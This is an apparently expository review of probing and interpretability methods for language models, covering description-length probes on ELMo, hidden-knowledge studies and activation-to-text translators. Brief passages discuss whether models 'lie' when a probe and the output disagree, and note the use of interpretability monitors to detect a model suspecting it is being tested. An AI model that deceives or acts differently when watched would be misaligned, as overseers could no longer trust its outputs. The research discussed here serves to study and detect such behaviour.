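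The online code encodes only the labels, not the probe itself. Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of the code length as the total minus the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final probe, trained on the whole dataset. If the fast learner's final probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the 16 labels would take 2.4 bits, which leaves 10.8 bits for the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this share as the area between the learning curve and the final loss. Attributing these bits to the probe was long an informal interpretation, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has now proved that this share is an upper bound on a form of description length for the trained parameters.

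Researchers should compare hidden states by total description length, because the probe's share alone can be smaller when the probe has learned less. For example, if the slow learner's final probe still gives correct labels a probability of 0.5, encoding the labels takes 16 bits and the probe's share is only 8 bits, less than the fast learner's 10.8.

### What the codes show about ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and random-tag control task. Each cell below shows the result for the real task first and the control task second.

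| ELMo layer | Accuracy (real / control) | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The accuracies differ slightly from Hewitt and Liang's because these are for the test sentences and theirs were for the development sentences. Without prediction, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits, so the online code on layer 1 compresses the real tags by a factor of 53 and the control tags by a factor of ten. The two tasks are less than six points apart in accuracy on layer 1, but the control task's online code is more than five times as long, at about 0.56 bits per word compared with 0.10 for the real tags.

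On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, yet the control task's code is 75 percent longer. Voita and Titov take this as a case in which description length is correct and accuracy is wrong, but I would expect the higher accuracy. A word's control tag depends only on the word, while its real part of speech can depend on the rest of the sentence, which layer 0 leaves out. The longer code is additional evidence that a probe needs many more examples to learn the random tags.

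The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. The probe begins with 1,024 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units. On layer 1, training cut this to 664 inputs and layers of 55 and 35 units for real tags, and to 824 inputs and layers of 272 and 260 units for control tags. Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes to find a good small probe, whereas here training determines the size.

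### Stability across probe settings

Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probes, which had one or two layers and 50 to 1,000 units per layer. On the model's layer 0, eight of the probes had higher accuracy on the control task, and the other two had higher accuracy on the real task. The real task had the shorter code for all ten probes, with both coding methods.

| Range over ten settings, ELMo layer 1 | Real task | Control task |
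|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5–97.8% | 82.0–92.7% |
| Variational code, kilobits | 82–85 | 468–648 |
| Online code, kilobits | 87–96 | 477–790 |

The code lengths for the real task barely change across probe settings, but the longest online code for the control task is about two thirds longer than the shortest. The paper's claim that description length needs no search for settings therefore holds for which task has the shorter code and for the real task's code length, but the difference between the two tasks' code lengths still depends on the probe.

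Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy when only the random seed changed. Accuracy was higher for layer 1 than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 against 97.31 percent), but higher for layer 2 with another (97.48 against 97.38 percent). The code lengths differed clearly between the two layers for all five seeds.

### Comparison with a random network

In another experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the parameters above them with random ones. They compared this network with the trained ELMo on seven tasks. These are the online codes for five of them, in kilobits:

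| Task | Word vectors | Trained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 2 | Random, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 | 192 | 216 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 570 | 680 | 1,081 |
| Type of named entity | 40 | 27 | 26 | 35 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 | 51 | 55 | 65 |
| Relation between two nouns | 15.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

On parts of speech, the trained first layer is only 2.1 points more accurate than the random one (97.8 against 95.7 percent), but the random layer's code is 53 percent longer. Much of the benefit of training doesn't show up in accuracy because a probe can use information about a word's neighbors even after a random layer has processed it.

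The two codes sometimes rank layers differently. For named entities and for relations between nouns, the online code is slightly shorter on layer 2, while the variational code is shorter on layer 1 (27 against 30 kilobits, and 8.0 against 8.4). Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse for all tasks, but the online code doesn't support this in these two cases. For phrases that refer to the same thing, the variational code is longer on the trained second layer than on the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), whereas the online code is much shorter on the trained layer (55 against 65). A difference of a few percent under one code is therefore weak evidence for a ranking.

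### Which layer is better depends on the measure

For parts of speech, ELMo's first layer is better than its second according to both codes, but worse according to selectivity and to the difference in code length between the control task and the real task.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online code for the real task | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |
| Selectivity | 5.6 points | 7.9 points | 2 |
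| Control code minus real code | 419 kilobits | 602 kilobits | 2 |

The same disagreement appears in all ten settings, so it isn't specific to one probe. From layer 1 to layer 2, the real task's code grows by 19 kilobits and the control task's by 202. Layer 2 has the larger gap only because random tags for words are harder to memorize from its hidden states. The gap could widen further if a layer's hidden states made words harder to identify, even if parts of speech became no easier to learn from them.

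The code length for the real task directly shows which layer makes parts of speech easiest to learn, and it favors layer 1. It doesn't settle Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 leads because its hidden states reveal word identity more easily. An experimenter could test that by giving the probes for both layers the layer 0 word vector as an additional input. If layer 1's lead came only from word identity, it should then mostly disappear.

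### Dependence on the size of the dataset

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that ranking representations by description length can give different results depending on the number of labels. Suppose one layer's hidden states contain a noisy copy of the label, so a probe needs 0.5 bits per label however many labels it sees. On another layer, the probe needs 2 bits per label for the first 100 labels, then learns the pattern and needs none. The noisy layer has the shorter code with 200 labels (100 bits against 200), but the longer one with 1,000 labels (500 bits against 200).

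Whitney and colleagues found such a reversal when they repeated the ELMo test. The code for the word vectors was 12 percent shorter than the code for layer 1 with 461 labels, but 76 percent longer with 474,838. The total code length also keeps growing as long as the final probe makes any errors, so code lengths from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable.

They propose to fix the target instead of the dataset. The researcher chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task, and adds up only the loss above it:

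$$\text{surplus}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(n)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $L(n)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $n$ labels. They call this the surplus description length. Once the probe reaches the target, more data changes nothing. If it never reaches the target, the software can report that the result is only a lower bound. A simpler version counts the labels that the probe needs to reach the target.

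None of ELMo's layers reached a target loss of 0.1 with 461 labels, so the method gave no ranking. With the full dataset, layer 1 reached the target after about 238,000 labels and layer 2 after about 475,000, while the word vectors never did. Layer 1's surplus was about 40 percent of layer 2's, which agrees with Voita and Titov's ranking.

The choice of target can also reverse a ranking. In the two-layer example, a target of 0.6 bits gives the noisy layer a surplus of zero and the other layer a surplus of 140 bits. With a target of 0.1 bits, the noisy layer's surplus is infinite and the other layer's is 190 bits. The advantage of setting a target is that the researcher has to state what counts as success, whereas the size of a dataset often depends on what was available. Whitney and colleagues accept that other measures suit other situations. A probe's accuracy on new examples may be a reasonable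 guide if no more data will ever exist, and mutual information may be one if labels are free and unlimited.

In the published version of their paper, from November 2020, Voita and Titov don't discuss this objection in their review of related work. They do respond to Pimentel and colleagues, who had called for a definition of how easily a probe can extract information, by offering the probe's share of the code as that definition. The objection is weaker against Voita and Titov's own comparisons, because they use the same large dataset for every layer. The online code also provides the points of a learning curve without extra work, so anyone who uses it can check whether the curves for two layers still cross near the end of the data.

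### Other objections

The variational code depends on the prior. *Pareto Probing* notes that a researcher could choose a prior that makes almost any favored probe look simple. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same criticism of two-part codes in general, because a model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. It treats the online code as a practical way around this problem, but that code still depends on the probe's design, its training procedure and the order of the examples.

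*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) reduces the dependence on any one probe by switching between several as the data grows. A simple probe usually predicts best after a few examples and a larger one after many, so the switching code can perform nearly as well as the best probe at each stage.

*Pareto Probing* also shows why simplicity can't be the only goal. If researchers judge inputs only by what very simple probes can learn from them, the best input is a list with a one in the position of the current word and zeros everywhere else. This list makes the word easy to identify but contains no information about the sentence. Description length avoids this extreme by also counting the probe's errors, but it can come close when there is little data, as when ELMo's word vectors ranked first with 461 labels.

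The method also needs labels that fall into classes, so it can't be applied directly to a probe that predicts the distance between words in a sentence's structure, as *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) notes. That paper also measured the online code on versions of varying quality of CoVe, an older model trained to translate. Better versions generally had shorter codes, but the codes were indistinguishable over a wide range of quality. The measure may be insensitive, or those versions may have represented phrase structure about equally well.

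### Choosing between the codes

The online code is the better choice for most purposes. It works with an ordinary probe and its usual training procedure. Voita and Titov's first block contains 0.1 percent of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles the amount sent so far. This requires training ten probes, but their training sets together contain only about as many examples as the full dataset. Computing the probe's share of the description length requires one more probe, trained on the full dataset.

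The variational code is useful when the size of the probe is of interest, because it shows how many units the task needs. It requires a different kind of probe, a different loss and long training (200 passes through the data in the ELMo experiments). In earlier research, it compressed image labels much worse than the online code did. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method used in that research caused the poor compression, but the result is a reason to check important findings with the online code as well.

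### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent researchers mostly use the online code, and some apply it to inputs other than hidden states. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, studied methods that score how much each word of a prompt contributed to the answer. In one example, a model has stored that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but the prompt says they are in Ankara. The researchers trained a probe on the five highest scores to predict whether the model had answered from the prompt or from its stored knowledge, and reported the online code in bits per example. They used it alongside a mutual information score, which doesn't penalize complexity and can overfit. Both measures showed similar trends across five open models.

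*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with control tasks to study Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. It continuously updates one probe, mixing in older examples, instead of training a new probe for every block. By its standard, a selective probe should not compress the control labels at all. The probes on ELMo would fail this test, since they compressed the control tags by a factor of at least five in every setting. The standard suits labels with no learnable pattern better than random tags that are fixed for each word.

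Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the online code to a whole language model during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They want to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. Their measure is

$$\text{excess}=L_{\text{online}}-n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

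where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. It differs from the surplus of Whitney and colleagues in that it subtracts the loss the model actually reached, so it works on any finite dataset and nobody has to choose a target. Random labels produce an excess near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples. The order of the examples still affects the result, so they recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several.

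Other researchers still compare layers without description length. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) ran more than 54,000 evaluations on Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models and compared accuracies. The best place to probe was, on average, about 60 percent of the way through the model. *Where meaning lives* (2026) ranked the layers of ten models by selectivity for 58 features of word meaning, and the best layer was never the last. Its probes predict numerical values, so the usual form of description length would need changes to apply.

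### What a factual probe would need

To apply the online code to facts, a researcher could label question-and-answer pairs as correct or incorrect and measure how many bits it takes to transmit those labels with a probe trained on the hidden states. Without a probe, the labels for 2,000 pairs take 2,000 bits. Voita and Titov's smallest block, 0.1 percent of the data, would contain only two pairs, so blocks of 125, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs would make more sense.

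All the pairs about one person should go into the same block, just as they should stay on one side of a split between training and test data. The researcher should shuffle each person's pairs as a group and average the result over several orders.

The labels should also be balanced. If 90 percent of the answers are incorrect, a probe that has learned only this frequency needs 0.47 bits per label and compresses the message by about half without using the hidden states. If balancing isn't possible, the experimenter should compare the probe's code with one based on the label frequencies. The experimenter should also measure the code for word vectors without context and for a model with random parameters. If those codes are nearly as short as the code for the trained hidden states, the trained states add little information beyond the names themselves.

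Sending the answers themselves, such as people's birthplaces, would be harder. The probe would give tiny probabilities to towns that first appear in later blocks. A town with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits to encode, and one with a probability of zero makes the code infinitely long. Grünwald and Roos recommend estimates that never reach zero, which keeps the code finite, but new towns would still take many bits. Countries of birth would work better if the first block contained several people from each.

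## Comparing what a probe finds inside the model with what the model answers

Selectivity and description length help researchers judge a probe, but they don't show whether it finds anything missing from the model's answers. To find out, researchers have to score the probe and the model's output on the same questions in the same way. Gekhman and colleagues use the pair score described earlier for both, which is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one.

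One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scored two correct answers and three wrong ones, which make six pairs. (The original example has a fourth wrong answer, Stellantis.)

| Answer | Answer probability | Length-normalized probability | Probability of "True" | Probe |
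|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Because the answer probability is a product of token probabilities, long answers tend to score low. Length normalization corrects for this by taking the $n$th root for an answer of $n$ tokens:

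$$P_{\text{norm}}(a\mid q)=P(a\mid q)^{1/n}.$$

Here the correction makes the result worse. The figures are consistent with two tokens for "Volvo" and three for "BMW Group", so "BMW Group" gains more from the correction and moves just ahead of "Volvo".

For the probability of "True", the model sees the question with a proposed answer and chooses between A for correct and B for incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. "Volvo Buses" scores well, although the model would almost never write it. But it only ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking.

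The probe is a linear classifier that takes as input the hidden state for the question and answer together. It ranks all six pairs correctly. Its highest score is 0.465, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it would reject every answer, but this doesn't affect the pair score, which depends only on the order of the answers.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts, by Gekhman and colleagues' definition, if some internal score $T$ beats every score $S$ that uses only the output probabilities:

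$$\bar K(T)>\max_{S}\bar K(S)+\Delta.$$

$\bar K$ is the average pair score over all the facts, and the margin $\Delta$ rules out differences that could be due to chance.

### The study

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and another model judged which were correct. They added the Wikidata answer if it was not among the samples, which happened for 64 percent of questions.

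If researchers simply label a model's answers to train a probe, most of the correct ones come from questions the model can answer and most of the incorrect ones from questions it can't. The probe could then learn to recognize familiar questions instead of telling right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained only on questions the model answered correctly when picking the most probable token at each step. For each of these questions, they raised the temperature to 2 and sampled until they also had a wrong answer.

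The probe had the highest average pair score for all three models on all four relations. On average, it scored 40 percent higher than the best output-based score, as it would if, for example, the probe ranked 70 percent of pairs correctly and the best output-based score ranked 50 percent correctly. This relative gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

The relative gap can be large only where the output-based scores do badly. No pair score can exceed 100 percent, so Gemma's average gap of 57 percent means that its best output-based score ranked at most 64 percent of pairs correctly on at least one relation. Random scores would rank about 50 percent correctly. Llama's gap was smaller because its probability of "True" ranked pairs comparatively well.

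In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 percent if the answer's probability must also be below 1 percent. More sampling would probably not have helped much. A model that writes an answer 0.3 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of never writing it in 1,000 attempts ($0.997^{1000}$), so most of these answers must be rarer than that.

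### Using the probe to choose an answer

If a probe can tell which answers are correct, software could sample many answers and return the one the probe ranks highest. These are the averages for the three models:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest answer probability | 22.3% |
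| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the recorded answer added | 32.0% |
| A correct answer whenever the samples include one | 44.3% |

The probe outperforms ordinary generation by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12 percent. It is only 1.4 points better than choosing by answer probability, which needs no training or access to hidden states. The comparison leaves out the best output-based score, the probability of "True", so the benefit of reading hidden states could be even smaller.

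Gemma had the largest gap in pair scores but gained least from this method, at 4.4 percent, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 14.9 percent. The two measures can differ because a correct answer can get a high pair score by beating most of its rivals, but it must beat all of them to be chosen.

### Other explanations for the gap

Unlike the output-based scores, the probe learned from labelled answers. Its training questions shared no facts with the test, so it can't have learned the test answers directly, but it may have learned what a correct answer usually looks like.

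One possible cue is the wording of the answer. For training, Gekhman and colleagues treated as correct only the answers that matched Wikidata's wording, and they sampled wrong answers at a high temperature. In the test, the added answers also had Wikidata's wording, and all the wrong answers came from the model. A probe that had learned to prefer Wikidata's style of naming would therefore have an advantage. Adding wrong answers from Wikidata, such as another person's spouse, would show how much this matters.

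The question can also hint at the answer. The filter that removes questions containing their own answer did not catch the B58 question, because the recorded answer is "Volvo Buses" and the question says only "Volvo". A probe could rank both correct answers first just by favoring names that share a word with the question.

The probe probably learned more than which answers the model tends to give. The correct answers in its training data were the model's own first choices, so a probe that had learned only this preference would rank an answer the model never sampled near the bottom. The probe's success in choosing among sampled answers also can't depend on the answers added from Wikidata. So the hidden states probably contain useful information that the three output-based scores miss, but the size of the gap is less certain.

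The definition of hidden knowledge also sets a very high standard, because the probe has to beat every possible output-based score. Gekhman and colleagues tested three, each with one prompt. They didn't try to optimize the prompt for generating answers, and they note that a carefully written one might do much better. Their definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, but they used only one wording of each to limit computation. They may therefore have counted some facts as hidden that the model would have given if asked differently.

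### When the probe and the output disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined an earlier suggestion that models "lie" when a probe finds the right answer and the output is wrong. Asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, for example, a model might favor "yes" while a probe on its hidden states favors "no". They compared linear probes with the outputs of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two possible answers each. These are the results for GPT-J:

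| | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | SciQ (science questions) | CREAK (true or false statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output each were. They used "deception" only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, without implying that the model intends anything. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Most other disagreements occurred when the probe or the output was uncertain. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, which made it less likely to be confident in a wrong answer.

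The output was also right on some questions where the probe was not. Liu and colleagues combined the two,

$$p_{\text{combined}}=\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{output}},$$

and chose the weight $\lambda$ on 500 separate examples. On SciQ the combination beat the probe by almost two points. The output must therefore have contained something useful that this linear probe missed, even though the model computes its output from its hidden states. A probe's score minus the output's score is not a count of hidden facts, because each can succeed where the other fails.

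On CREAK, GPT-J's output was no better than chance, and the probe beat it by more than 20 points. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and think a better one probably exists, especially for CREAK. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs so that its output, like the probe, could benefit from labelled data. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that training explains a good part of the probe's lead.

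### Asking the model or reading its probabilities

Output-based scores can also disagree with each other. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing what models have learned about English. To test whether a model prefers "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview", an experimenter can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "arrow" and "interview", or ask the model which word is more likely to come next.

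Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions, using six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking. The more a question differed from plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Questions about grammar worked better when the prompt showed a correct and an incorrect sentence together than when it showed each one alone. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question of this kind doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

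Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite for facts. For every model and relation, asking the model whether an answer was correct and reading the probability of "True" worked better than using the probability of the answer itself. The difference may arise because Hu and Levy's sentences differ in only a word or two, so most other influences on their probabilities cancel out. Company names such as "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" differ in length and in how common they are, and a model has to divide its probability among several names for the same company. The newer models may also be better at judging answers. Since neither method is always best, an experimenter with access to token probabilities should try both before calling a fact hidden.

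### Probes on new tasks

A probe that detects a general signal for truth should also work on questions unlike those in its training data. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, using four models and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and commonsense reasoning. They trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was correct, then tested it on the other nine.

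Most of the transferred probes did better than chance, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's token probabilities alone did about as well in most cases. Results for other models were similar. The probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals for correctness instead of one. Their measure favored the probes, because it counted a probe that was consistently wrong on a new dataset as having found a reversed signal.

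Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations, so their results don't show that it would work for birthplaces or capital cities.

Where researchers read the hidden states also makes a large difference. Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions with Mistral, a probe on the last token of the whole response had an AUROC of 0.71, and one on the last token of the answer had 0.85. The best output-based score was 0.75, so probing only the end of the response would have shown no advantage over the output.

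Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. This helped little when the model was already mostly right, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. Sorting questions into these groups requires the answer key, so nobody could count on such gains for a new question.

### Probes on altered sentences

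A probe can also fail because the wording has changed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could separate true statements from false ones after changes that mostly kept their meaning, such as typing errors, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and the word order of Yoda from Star Wars ("Much to learn, you still have"). Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the probes had a chance to adapt.

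The study tested ten models from four families and measured how unusual each altered text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the text's tokens lower probabilities. On simple, unaltered statements, linear probes, larger probes and the probability that the model assigned to "True" all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and they fell about as steeply even on questions that the model answered correctly in a normal test.

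Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. That may be too strong, because a typing error in a name can make it unclear who the statement is about, and a probe may need more training examples when the text is noisy. The results for translations are harder to explain in these ways, because translations hurt the probes more than their perplexity would predict. A badly trained probe also can't explain the drop in the probability of "True", since that method trains no probe and uses only six examples in the prompt.

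Negation had little effect on the retrained probes. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, and Haller and colleagues attribute that failure to the probes, not to the model's hidden states. When a probe fails on new wording, researchers should therefore retrain it on examples in that wording before concluding that the information is missing.

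As perplexity rose, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to "True" fell faster than the probes' scores did. More varied wording could therefore widen the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, provided the probe's training data included the new wordings.

### Translating hidden states into text

A probe can detect only what its labels define, but other tools turn a hidden state into words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, which shows the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's interpretability team, instead uses the average effect of small changes to a hidden state on later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that leaves out groups of hidden states that give poor readings and filters spurious words from the results. This version shows the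 intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as preliminary work.

These lenses produce lists of words. Researchers can get sentences by inserting a hidden state into a prompt in place of a token and having a language model describe it. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states in this way. The training examples require hidden states whose contents researchers already know, for instance because they wrote the text that produced them.

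Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this need. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. One turns a hidden state $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the explanation alone, giving $\hat h(z)$. Training rewards explanations that lead to a close match. The quality measure is

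$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. It is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds every hidden state perfectly. Both copies start with training on summaries of ordinary text, which brings the measure to between 0.3 and 0.4. After full training it reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

The explanations sometimes contain false details, such as a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. They also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted the change back into numbers and added it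 to the hidden state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

That is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to recover facts, because these explanations get specific details wrong, such as which king the text is about. The translator also stores facts in its own parameters, so if a hidden state shows only that the text is about the capital of Connecticut, the translator could add "Hartford" itself. Powerful probes have long raised the same concern, but it is more extreme here. A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, since the second copy could also supply the missing detail from its own parameters.

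Anthropic uses such tools mainly to look for things a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that this work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Monitors based on these tools already run in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

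Facts would make a good test of a translator's reliability because the right answers are known. An experimenter could collect hidden states from questions about real and invented buses, then count how often the translator names a manufacturer and how often it is right. If the translator names a manufacturer just as often for invented buses, its answers for real ones are weak evidence of what the model has stored.

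## Telling a missing fact from a fact the model fails to recall

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it for that question. More training data can supply missing facts, but it may do little for stored facts that the model can't recall. Calderon and colleagues designed their test to tell these cases apart.

### When a model encodes or knows a fact

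Each fact in the test comes from a Wikipedia article and connects two entities. The entity that the article mentions earlier is the subject, and the later one is the object. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. If $c_q$ of a model's eight answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}.$$

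A model encodes a fact $f$ if its grade is above one half on at least one of two tasks, $\mathcal E_f$:

$$\exists q\in\mathcal E_f:\; g(q)>0.5.$$

Both tasks give the model the article's text up to the point where the object would appear. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished sentence, because a chat model might continue the sentence acceptably without mentioning the object.

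A model knows a fact if its grade is above one half on all four ordinary questions, $\mathcal Q_f$, which come without the article:

$$\forall q\in\mathcal Q_f:\; g(q)>0.5.$$

There are two wordings in each direction. A model recalls a fact if it both encodes and knows it.

The models answer the ordinary questions both with and without thinking, the text a model writes before its answer. Thinking is off for the encoding tasks because a model could use it to work out an answer it hadn't stored.

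One of the articles describes Love and Money, a band from Glasgow. Three former members of the band Friends Again founded it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The completion task breaks off just before his name. A direct question asks for the bassist, and a reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with the three others. This fact can end up in any of five profiles:

| Profile | What the model does | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
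|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Can't name Paterson even with the article, and fails an ordinary question even with thinking | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Names him with the article, but fails an ordinary question even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Names him with the article, but answers all four questions only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
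| Direct recall | Names him with the article and answers all four questions without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't name him with the article, but answers all four questions with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

In the last profile, the model may have combined other facts or guessed well, or the encoding tasks may have missed a fact it had stored. A recall failure can be mild. A model that always answers three of the questions correctly and the fourth only half the time gets the same profile as a model that answers none of them.

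### What 13 models encode and recall

The test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four ordinary questions and a multiple-choice version of each ordinary question. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions. A Google Search check then removed facts whose questions had more than one possible answer. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers.

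GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They encode but fail to recall without thinking 26 to 34 percent of all the facts. If a fact counts as recalled when the model recalls it either with or without thinking, the failures drop to 11 to 12 percent. The paper concludes that recall, not storage, now limits the accuracy of such models.

It also argues that larger models store more facts without necessarily recalling them better. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85 percent in the one-billion-parameter model to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rise from 13 to 32 percent. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, so one that encodes few facts can't have many recall failures. As a share of the facts each model encodes, recall failures fall from about 90 percent to 41 percent,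 so by that measure the larger Gemma models recall much better.

Recall is weaker for rare facts, here those from the least viewed fifth of pages. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5 percent of rare facts and 99.5 percent of facts from the most viewed fifth, a gap of five points, while the gap in recall is 21 points. Most models also do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The table shows recall of encoded facts, and its last column gives the share of failures without thinking that became successes with thinking.

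| | Without thinking | With thinking | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 95% | 70% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | 93% | 73% |

The middle column is slightly too high because it doesn't subtract facts that a model knows only when thinking is off. Calderon and colleagues emphasize that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. It does add more points for rare facts and reverse questions, but those groups also had more failures to recover. Thinking recovered a smaller share of failures on rare facts than on popular ones, and about the same share on reverse questions as on forward ones.

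In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of all the facts that a model encoded but didn't know, and at most about 20 percent of those it didn't encode.

### How much of the gap the scoring creates

A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on four out of four. These criteria would produce a gap between the two rates even if the article's text had no effect. If every task succeeded independently 90 percent of the time, a model would encode $1-0.1^2=99$ percent of facts and know $0.9^4=66$ percent. GPT-5's actual figures are 95 and 62 percent.

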